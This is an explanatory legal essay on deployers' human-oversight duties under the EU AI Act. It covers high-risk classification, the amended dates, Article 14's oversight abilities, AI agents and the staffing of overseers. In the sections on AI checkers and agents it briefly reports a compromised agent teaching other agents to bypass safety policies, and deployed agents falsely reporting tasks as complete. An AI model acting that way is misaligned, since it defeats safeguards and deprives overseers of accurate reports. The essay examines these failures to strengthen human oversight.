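# Human oversight duties of deployers under the EU AI Act and the limits of blaming the model

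## Who counts as a deployer, which systems are high-risk and when the duties begin

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples of the Act's four levels of risk. A few practices, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers, are legal under strict conditions. Most other systems are subject to light duties or none.

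The strict conditions bind both the organisations that build high-risk systems and those that use them. A user has to follow the builder's instructions, put competent people in charge of human oversight (the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, disregard, override and stop a system) and act when the system goes wrong. If such a system wrongly rejects a job applicant or cuts off a benefit, the user may want to blame the model, the vendor or the employee at the screen. How far that defence can go depends first on whom the Act binds, for which systems and from what date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates when it came into force on 27 July 2026.

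### Provider and deployer

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark.

If a retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants from a software firm and uses it to fill vacancies, the firm is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The recruiter who consults the rankings is neither, because she works under the retailer's authority. A retailer that built the tool itself for its own hiring would be both provider and deployer.

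An organisation can be a deployer even if another organisation takes the final decision. For example, a credit agency may run a scoring system and pass the scores to banks, landlords or telephone companies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the main guide to such questions, treats the agency as the deployer and the system as high-risk.

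The provider is responsible for classifying a system based on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. If a vendor presents a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. A vendor whose advertising shows recruiters using the product cannot rely on a line in its terms of service that forbids recruitment use. If the vendor has properly excluded such uses and a customer still ranks job applicants with the tool, the customer may itself become a provider under Article 25.

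The European Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final text by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one. The draft is still the best evidence of how the Commission reads Article 6, the article on classification, though the July amendments have made parts of it out of date.

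### The two routes to high-risk status

The first route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex lists particular uses within each area. A system in one of these areas whose purpose matches no listed use is not high-risk by this route, even if its effects are serious. The Commission can change the list only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

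In employment, the list covers recruitment and selection, decisions on promotion and dismissal, task allocation based on personal traits or behaviour, and performance monitoring. It clearly covers the retailer's ranking tool. The European Commission classes a similar product, which labels candidates "high fit" or "low fit", as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Software that helps candidates improve their own CVs is not covered, because the candidate, not the employer, controls it.

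For credit, the annex covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or produce their credit scores. It does not cover systems that detect financial fraud or tools that assess only companies.

The credit category excludes fraud detection systems, but the public benefits category does not. The annex covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to judge eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud so that a human case handler can investigate. The Commission counts it as high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension. Software that only routes an application to the right office is not covered.

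The draft's policing example is a score that estimates whether a young detainee will reoffend. The system is high-risk even though police consider the score alongside other information and the competent authorities take the final decision. Forecasts of where burglaries are likely fall outside this high-risk use if they have no link to identifiable people. Article 5 bans systems that predict a person's offending solely from profiling or personality traits.

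The second route to high-risk classification is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws on toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances and other products. The AI system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before sale.

"Safety component" is the difficult term. The European Commission illustrates it with household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion is designed for efficiency, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A system that only adjusts heating schedules is not a safety component, because its failure leaves people cold or with a higher bill. The July amendments changed the surrounding text but not this result. New Article 6(1a) excludes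 systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of functions, such as convenience or performance optimisation, while Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

The amendments changed much more for machinery. They moved the EU's machinery law from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a handful of the Act's articles apply, and these do not include Article 26, which contains the main duties of deployers. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, but it only has to carry over the technical requirements and certain provider duties. A factory that uses an AI-controlled press will therefore find its obligations in machinery and workplace-safety law rather than Article 26.

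### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system can match a use in Annex III and still escape high-risk status. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt it if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
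- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as supplying a case handler with the relevant legal provisions.

Under each of these conditions, the system does not materially influence the outcome of the decision. The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For example, filing visa documents into fixed folders is procedural, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is a judgement on the evidence. Similarly, providing general legal references is preparatory, but making a recommendation on the individual case is not, even if an official is free to reject it.

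A system that profiles people within an Annex III use is always high-risk, however modest its task, so it cannot qualify for the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of an individual, such as performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. The European Commission applies the rule even when the people profiled are the decision-makers. It gives the example of a tool that looks for deviations from a company's past recruitment decisions. The tool might qualify under the third condition, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The retailer's ranking tool loses it too, because estimating how well a named applicant would do the job is profiling.

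According to the European Commission, a system is not exempt from high-risk status merely because it advises a human who takes the final decision, although vendors and their customers often argue that it is. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement at the end of the process does not change. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight removed that status, a provider could escape the rules by meeting one of them. In the employment category, the draft specifies that systems "intended to make decisions" include those where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the output.

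Human involvement has a limited bearing on whether a system is exempt. It can help the provider show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, and some of the draft's examples rely on it quite heavily. A tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits official is exempt because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A tool that transcribes and summarises an interview is also exempt, provided the case handler was present and can check the summary. These examples are less secure than the ones about filing and scheduling, because a summary that omits a diagnosis can change an outcome, and an official with forty files to close may read nothing else. If a deployer lets officials routinely rely on the summary alone, the basis for the exemption no longer holds, whatever the provider wrote in its assessment.

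The exemption removes the deployer's high-risk duties along with the provider's, but the deployer has no part in the assessment. The provider makes it, documents it before marketing the system and registers the system in an EU database, which the European Commission encourages buyers to consult. A market surveillance authority (the body that enforces the Act, usually national) can examine the classification, order the provider to correct it and fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

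### Several components, one decision

A recruitment product might have one module that extracts text from CVs, a second that compares the text with the job description, and a third that drafts interview invitations. The first looks procedural on its own, but the European Commission would assess all three as a single AI system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and no module would then keep its exemption. The stated aim is to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system up. The same principle applies to agentic systems, in which several AI components coordinate and act through linked steps.

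A component stays outside the high-risk category only if it is separable and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence the case. A scheduling tool would probably stay outside if it books interviews after a recruiter has chosen the candidates, but probably not if it offers early slots to the best-ranked applicants.

The draft is less clear about who is responsible when a deployer combines tools itself, such as a CV parser from one vendor and a language model from another, perhaps for a purpose neither vendor intended. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which governs responsibilities along the supply chain. Until they appear, an employer that connects such tools cannot safely assume that it is only a deployer.

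### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The EU's amending Regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers. As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to any deployer, so no court can have found one in breach of them.

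According to recital 40 of the amending Regulation, the legislature postponed the obligations because standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, and member states were late in setting up their national authorities. In the legislature's view, keeping the original date would not have justified the extra implementation costs.

The history of the standards supports the first reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management for providers, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

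These standards are mainly for providers, but deployers needed the extra time too, partly because their duties depend on what providers do first. A deployer can hardly follow instructions for use that the provider does not yet have to write, or staff oversight measures that the provider does not yet have to build in. The delay does not suspend other rules. The Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the GDPR already governs automated decisions about people.

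### Systems already on the market

Many systems already in use will remain outside the high-risk rules even after the new dates. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the cut-off date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date on. The cut-off date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless of a system's age.

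The test applies to the type and model of a system rather than to each copy. Under Recital 39, the decisive date is when the first unit was lawfully placed on the EU market or put into service there. Suppose the software firm first sold its ranking tool in early 2027 and has not changed the design since. A retailer that buys the tool in 2029 benefits from the rule just as much as one that has used it from the start.

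A bank that keeps an unchanged credit-scoring system from 2026 will owe none of the Act's high-risk duties for that system in 2028, or in 2035, because Article 111(2) sets no end date for private deployers. An update can end this protection, and the vendor often controls updates. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a "significant change" with the "substantial modification" defined in Article 3. That definition compares the change with what the provider foresaw in its initial conformity assessment, which an older system may never have had. It is therefore open to argument whether a retrained model, or a new language model behind the same interface, counts as a substantial modification. A bank that means to rely on Article 111(2) will need evidence of when the model first reached the market and what the vendor has changed since, and would do well to secure that evidence by contract.

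For public authorities, the exemption for older systems is temporary. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed the design. A benefits office that has run the same fraud-flagging tool since 2025 has until then to appoint its overseers and set up its procedures. The exemption has no end date for private banks, so two people refused loans in 2031 because of similar scores may have different protection under the Act, though not under the GDPR, depending only on the age of the software.

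## What the Act means by human oversight

Article 14 sets out the human oversight required for high-risk systems. Having this oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The article's duties fall mainly on providers, who must supply a system that people can oversee, while Article 26 requires deployers to assign those people. Deployers still need to know Article 14 well because it describes what their staff should be able to do when overseeing the system.

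The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change Article 14. There is little official interpretation of the article. The European Commission has so far published draft guidelines on classification only, and the standards bodies have not finished prEN 18229-1, the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guide that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

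### What the provider has to supply

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use, so testing before sale is not enough. The Act does not define "effectively", but the rest of the article partly explains what it means.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider therefore cannot sell a poor model and count on the deployer's staff to catch its mistakes. Oversight also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, the provider of a CV-ranking tool can foresee that busy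 recruiters will read only the top ten applications, even if the instructions are to read them all.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build a measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might hold back each rejection letter until a recruiter has opened the application. A measure for the deployer might be to have a second recruiter reread a sample of rejected applications each week. *Recital 73* (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override, and should help overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals guide the interpretation of the Act but do not themselves create duties.

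Commentators disagree about whether deployers must carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms. AESIA assumes that deployers must implement them. The Act's text supports AESIA's view, because Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system in accordance with those instructions. The objection is stronger when the instructions are vague, since a deployer told only to "ensure appropriate human review" has little to follow.

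### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A benefits office that uses a tool to flag possibly fraudulent claims can illustrate them.

Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. An official can do this if she knows that the tool performs poorly for self-employed claimants and can see that the number of flags doubled after last week's update, but not if her screen shows only one claim at a time with a red or green label. For a similar system that helps award aid to families, AESIA recommends giving staff accuracy figures and information on how consistently the system treats similar families.

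Point (b) concerns automation bias, which the Act defines as the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of it, in particular when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. An official relies too much on a system's flags by trusting them more than their accuracy warrants, and relies on them automatically by accepting them without considering them, even if the flags are usually right.

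Point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias, and whether that awareness leads to better decisions is a question for experiments on overseers. Providers can still design systems to counter this bias. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes during testing or training. For example, an insulin pump might propose the wrong dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor would have to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose, and the deployer would learn whether its staff can supervise the system. AESIA would confine this mode to test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could become a real one. Doctors who catch such an error learn what a plausible mistake looks like, which they may not learn from clicking through a slide about automation bias.

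Point (c) is the ability to interpret the output correctly. Suppose the fraud tool gives a claim a score of 80, meaning that 80% of claims score lower. If the official takes it for an 80% probability of fraud, she may suspend payments to people who are probably honest. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for the result to change. For example, the official might learn that the flag would disappear if two recorded addresses matched, so she would know to check the addresses.

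Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The official can do this if clearing a flagged claim releases the payment, but not if the software has already stopped the payment and only the vendor can restart it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of penalties and oversight, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. That reading is correct but incomplete, because the article also requires that the official be able to understand the score she is overriding.

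Point (e) goes beyond the system's output, which point (d) covers, and requires that overseers be able to intervene in the operation of the whole system or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. What counts as safe depends on the use. In the benefits office, a good stop procedure would send new claims to officials and leave current payments running. If the button froze every payment, officials would hesitate to press it even when the tool was plainly malfunctioning. AESIA also recommends a continuity plan so that the work the system supports can recover after a shutdown.

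### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A deployer may not act or decide based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

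Suppose a stadium operator lawfully uses cameras to look for banned fans, and the system matches a visitor to the list. Two staff members must each confirm the match before the operator turns him away. If the second clicks "confirmed" only because a colleague already has, she has not separately verified the match.

Recital 73 explains the rule by the serious consequences an incorrect match can have for the person concerned. It also aims to keep the procedure light, so the two people may work for the same or different organisations, one of them may be the person operating the system, and an automatic entry in the system's logs may be enough of a record. Article 12(3) requires these systems to be able to log who verified each result, when the system was in use, which database it searched and which input produced the match.

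The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force relying on this exception has to point to a law that makes this judgement, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. The exception fits poorly with the reason for the rule, because a wrong match by the police or at a border can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The only justification in the recital is "the specificities" of these fields.

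### Approving, intervening and being present

The two-person check is the only part of Article 14 that requires human approval for every decision. It applies "in addition" to the ordinary measures, which suggests that ordinary oversight does not require a person to approve each output.

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for several different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. Both differ from mere presence, in which a person receives information or gives an opinion but has no power over the result.

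The retailer that ranks job applicants could handle rejection letters in any of these ways:

| Arrangement | If the recruiter does nothing | Does she oversee the system? |
|---|---|---|
| She must approve each letter | No letter goes out | Only if she can judge the cases and refuse |
| She has 24 hours to block a letter | The letter goes out | Only if she monitors the letters and can tell when to block one |
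| She receives a copy of each letter | The letter goes out | No |

The timing of a review also affects whom it can help. A weekly audit can improve next month's rankings, but it cannot help an applicant whom the retailer has already rejected. If the retailer holds its letters to applicants until the audit is complete, the reviewer can still change the outcome. Baum and Laux therefore treat a review before release as a delayed form of real-time oversight, however long the review takes.

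Baum and Laux's central argument is that a person can be a necessary step in every decision and still oversee nothing. Suppose that no rejection goes out until a recruiter clicks "approve", and that she clicks without reading. She would approve a bad rejection as readily as a sound one, so she does not reduce the risk that the system creates. For Baum and Laux, an overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A recruiter with real power to block letters may meet this definition even though most letters go out without her involvement. Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 GDPR, whose wording, as they read it, concerns only whether a human took part in the decision.

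AESIA appears to take the opposite view. It usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when the volume is high, and it is wary of arrangements in which a human is only "on the loop". Part of the disagreement is about what that term means. AESIA uses it for review after the system has acted, and is concerned about harm to fundamental rights that is difficult to reverse. Baum and Laux's use of the term includes the power to stop a decision before it takes effect. A benefits office could reasonably follow both by requiring approval before anyone loses a payment, as AESIA advises, and counting that approval as oversight only if the official can assess the claim.

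Baum and Laux go further than the Act by defining oversight as a role outside the ordinary decision process. Article 14 does not mention loops, and a person who approves decisions can also have all five abilities. Baum and Laux accept that one person can fill both roles, but warn that someone who helps run a process may lose the distance she needs to supervise it. One remedy is a second, independent person who looks for patterns across many decisions. Another is a system that shows the recruiter where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

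### Rubber stamps, comments and AI checkers

A careful reviewer might approve everything for weeks if the system is accurate and the cases are routine. Baum and Laux allow for this, since a person who watches and deliberately does not intervene would still have stopped a defective output. A deployer can therefore learn little about the quality of the review from the approval rate alone. It would learn more from how long the reviewer spends on each case, whether she opens the file, and whether she catches errors deliberately planted in a test.

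If she approves the deliberate errors as well, she is not overseeing the system, and who is at fault depends on why. If the interface hides the evidence she needs, the provider has probably failed to meet Article 14. If the interface is good but her employer allows her ten seconds per claim, the deployer is at fault for how it has organised the work.

A reviewer who may comment but not override lacks the ability in point (d), however expert she is. Her comments can still contribute to oversight if they reach a colleague who can reverse the output before it takes effect. That colleague is then the overseer and needs the other abilities too. A provider might argue that an individual override is not "appropriate and proportionate" for its system. This is plausible for a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too quickly for a person to correct, but the argument is much weaker for a decision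 about a job or a benefit, which can usually wait.

A second AI system that checks the first cannot be the overseer, because Article 14 gives that role to natural persons. It can help, for example by flagging claims on which the two systems disagree for an official to examine. The official then has to understand the limits of both systems and may rely too heavily on either. Agreement between the systems is weak evidence if both run on the same model, since they may make the same mistakes. A checker may also be open to influence. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a case in which a compromised AI agent taught other agents to bypass safety policies.

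### Agents that act faster than people can review

AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision, are the hardest case for Article 14. An agent in a benefits office might request documents, search databases, write to claimants and suspend payments, hundreds of times an hour. If an official had to approve every step, the office would gain little from the agent, and the official would probably soon stop reading the requests. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that routing every action to a human reviewer satisfies the letter of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. It may not satisfy the letter either, because the article's text includes the word "effectively".

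Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) presupposes a form of control that is hard to establish over agents. They read the paragraph as assuming that overseers can understand the system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse what it does. Agents may work at a speed and scale that no human can follow, particularly when several interact. An emergency switch that shuts an agent down when certain events occur is useful only if someone has specified those events in advance, which is difficult in unfamiliar situations. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. The office can pay a wrongly suspended benefit later, but it cannot undo an eviction caused by the missed payment.

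Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to disclose enough to providers that build agents on them. These providers need to know how the model behaves so that they can help overseers interpret outputs and detect failures. The agent's own account may not supply the missing information. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes deployed agents that reported a task as complete when the actual state of the system contradicted the report. An official who reads only the agent's summaries therefore cannot monitor it in the sense of point (a).

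Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that people cannot usefully review every action of an agent, but argue that they can do much of the overseeing before the agent acts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which values it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand control to a human. Technical controls help keep the agent within these terms. Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next round.

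The main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a full diary, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision. A person who approved the refusals one at a time could easily miss this pattern. The leader can prevent it by stating beforehand that supervision has priority, and can detect it by reviewing the week as a whole.

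A benefits office could apply the same method. It could let the agent collect documents and draft letters freely, use a technical block to stop it from suspending a payment without an official's approval, and require it to pass any claim that mentions serious illness to a person. Each week an official would check which groups of claimants the agent had flagged most often.

This approach fits Article 14 reasonably well, and Recital 73 refers to constraints that the system cannot override. Baum and colleagues match their method to the abilities in points (a), (c), (d) and (e), but not to point (b). The omission matters because an official who inspects an agent's logs and justifications may come to trust them too readily. Advance planning is also not enough for point (d), which requires that an overseer be able to override the output "in any particular situation", because limits set beforehand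 do not reverse a wrong decision. The method therefore depends on the agent handing over difficult cases before it acts on them. Baum and colleagues accept this and present advance oversight as a complement to human intervention.

It is less clear who must do this work. Baum and colleagues think writing the agenda could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26, while the provider would have to build an agent that can follow it. They leave open whether writing the agenda could modify the system so substantially that the deployer becomes a provider under Article 25. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control if nobody uses them to change what the agent does.

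Baum and colleagues say that the record of deployed agents suggests current systems do not meet their conditions, and that organisations should defer high-risk uses until they do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* interprets Article 14 as requiring a case-by-case decision about how much human involvement an agent's action needs, and finds that no existing infrastructure can make that decision. The Act makes no exception for systems that are too fast to oversee, and Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the system's level of autonomy. In many of the uses listed in Annex III, however, only a few steps have serious consequences, and those steps are rarely urgent. For example, an agent can gather a claimant's documents in seconds, then wait a day for an official's approval before stopping a payment.

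## The people a deployer must assign to oversight

An official's approval protects a claimant only if the official can judge the case and has the time and power to refuse. The provider can design the screens and the stop button, but the deployer chooses and trains the official and sets their workload. Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This duty begins on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

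The Act defines none of these terms. The word "necessary" appears twice, and what is necessary most obviously depends on the work of overseeing the particular system. Recital 91 supports this reading by referring to what overseers need "to properly fulfil those tasks". A recruiter may therefore be qualified to oversee a tool that ranks applicants for shop work but not one that ranks surgeons.

### Natural persons with competence and training

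Natural persons are human beings, not companies or software. A deployer that assigns oversight to "the compliance department" has not met this requirement unless identifiable people in the department do the work. Article 26(2) allows these people to be contractors rather than employees. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) describes companies that dismissed senior staff and now pay them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them.

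A deployer does not meet the requirement to assign people to oversight if a contractor it assigns hands the reviewing to another AI system. McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded a model's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. They were not overseers under the Act, but a recruiter with too many applications might do the same, and her employer's records would still show a human reviewer. An authority could ask for the overseers' names, their hours, the arrangements for absences and proof that each has her own login.

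Competence includes knowledge of the field as well as the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives a hiring example. A provider says its tool selects candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold.

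The overseer still has to decide whether the shortlist is unfair. With numbers this small, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's statistic does not bind the overseer, who must consider EU non-discrimination law, which has so far given more weight to context than to fixed ratios. A data scientist who knows no employment law may lack the necessary competence, and so may an experienced recruiter who cannot interpret a selection rate. Because Article 26(2) refers to "persons", a deployer can arguably assign both, provided they review the cases together.

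A job title is weak evidence of competence. Qualifications and relevant experience are better evidence, and results on test cases with known errors are better still. Laux and Ruschemeier also mention testing people for susceptibility to bias before assigning them to oversight. They doubt that courts could rely on such tests yet, because there is no standard test for automation bias and psychologists dispute the value of the best-known test for unconscious bias.

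Article 26(2) lists training separately from competence, so even an expert needs to learn the particular system. Suitable training would cover the instructions for use and the system's known weaknesses, include practice on realistic cases, and continue after significant updates. Neither a general online course on AI nor a vendor's sales demonstration would be enough. To check this, an authority could compare the training materials with the instructions for use, and the session dates with the update dates.

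Some of the information that overseers need may not exist anywhere in the supply chain. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model. They found that the system's provider may struggle to obtain technical information about the model, which makes meaningful oversight harder for the deployer. A vendor cannot tell an employer about weaknesses it has never discovered, but the employer can run the tool on its own past applications and use the mistakes it finds to train its recruiters.

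### Authority and support

An overseer has authority if she can act on her own judgement. This depends partly on the software, which must let her change the result, and partly on her position in the organisation. A written rule that she may restore a rejected applicant or pause the tool without a manager's consent would satisfy the requirement. Only letting her send objections to the executive who bought the tool and wants it to succeed would not be enough.

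Incentives can also undermine formal authority. An overseer whose bonus depends on the number of files she closes has a reason to accept the system's output, because agreeing is usually quicker than investigating. The GDPR forbids organisations to dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for performing her tasks, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule for overseers. A regulator would therefore need to see performance targets as well as access rights and delegations of power. A record of past overrides would also help, especially if it shows how often a manager reversed them.

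*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) interprets Article 26(2) as requiring that an overseer have "epistemic access" (she can know enough about the system and the situation) and "causal power" (she can change what happens). The paper's own account of effective oversight also requires suitable intentions, for which it finds little direct equivalent in the Act. A well-trained and powerful overseer who does not care about the applicants could therefore satisfy the Act's wording. But an employer that knows she approves everything unread would struggle to argue that she is competent for the task.

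Support covers what the organisation provides for the overseer's work, such as time, access to the original files, and colleagues who can answer technical or legal questions. Article 14(5), as reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), requires the two people who verify a biometric match to have competence, training and authority, but does not mention support. Article 26(2) also requires support, which suggests that the legislature did not think a qualified person was enough.

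Time is probably the most important form of support. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload and task complexity among the causes of automation bias, along with tiredness, interface design and the social environment. They point out that the deployer, not the provider, controls the overseer's workload. An employer has not provided the necessary support if it gives its recruiters demanding daily quotas, or if the help desk replies after the rejection letters have gone out.

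Staffing plans, caseloads and the times at which the overseer recorded her decisions would be useful evidence of this. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine these time stamps for signs of inattention. One quick approval proves little because some cases are easy, but several hundred approvals at four-second intervals would be hard to explain.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, market surveillance authorities can demand documents, enter business premises and carry out unannounced inspections to obtain such evidence. Article 26(12) obliges deployers to cooperate. Article 26(2) does not expressly require a deployer to document its choice of overseers, but a deployer with no records will find it hard to answer an inspector's questions.

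*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cautions that assigning and training an overseer, though outsiders can observe it, is a poor proxy for real oversight. An authority that asks only for an appointment letter and a training certificate will therefore learn little about whether the overseer could do the job. It will learn more from caseloads, time stamps and test results.

### The deployer's freedom to organise oversight

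Under Article 26(3), deployers may decide how to use their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures "indicated by the provider", including which department does the work, how many people to assign and whether to use contractors. Suppose the instructions for a ranking tool require a second recruiter to reread a sample of rejected applications each week. The retailer may decide who rereads them and on which day, but it may not stop the rereading to save money.

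This wording counts against the view of Gardhouse and colleagues that deployers need not carry out the provider's measures. It assumes that deployers will implement them, as does Article 14(3), which refers to measures "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". The duty to implement them comes from Article 26(1), so it stands even if, as a critic could object, Article 26(3) only protects a freedom and cannot create a duty. Article 26(3) lets the deployer decide only how to organise the measures.

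Even if the provider's instructions are vague, Article 26(2) still requires the deployer to assign qualified and supported people, and the deployer may add its own checks. Article 26(3) leaves other duties under EU and national law intact, so an employer's freedom to organise oversight does not exempt it from employment law or the GDPR.

### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 sets a broader duty that has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. In its original form, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

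The European Union's amending Regulation softened this duty in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others, including contractors, who operate AI systems on their behalf. The measures must take account of these people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people on whom the organisation will use the system. Under the new text, organisations do not have to guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual.

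Recital 8 of the amending Regulation explains that a strict duty would not suit every type of organisation and would burden smaller businesses in particular. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign overseers who actually have the necessary competence. Under Recital 91, this includes "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". The disclaimer that an employer need not guarantee anyone's AI literacy does not relax this requirement, because it applies to "this obligation", meaning the duty in Article 4 to take measures. An employer may thus have a member of staff who failed the AI course, but it may not assign her to oversee its hiring tool if she lacks the knowledge that the task requires. The Act's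 penalties also separate the two duties, since Article 99(4), which sets maximum fines for various breaches, lists Article 26 but not Article 4.

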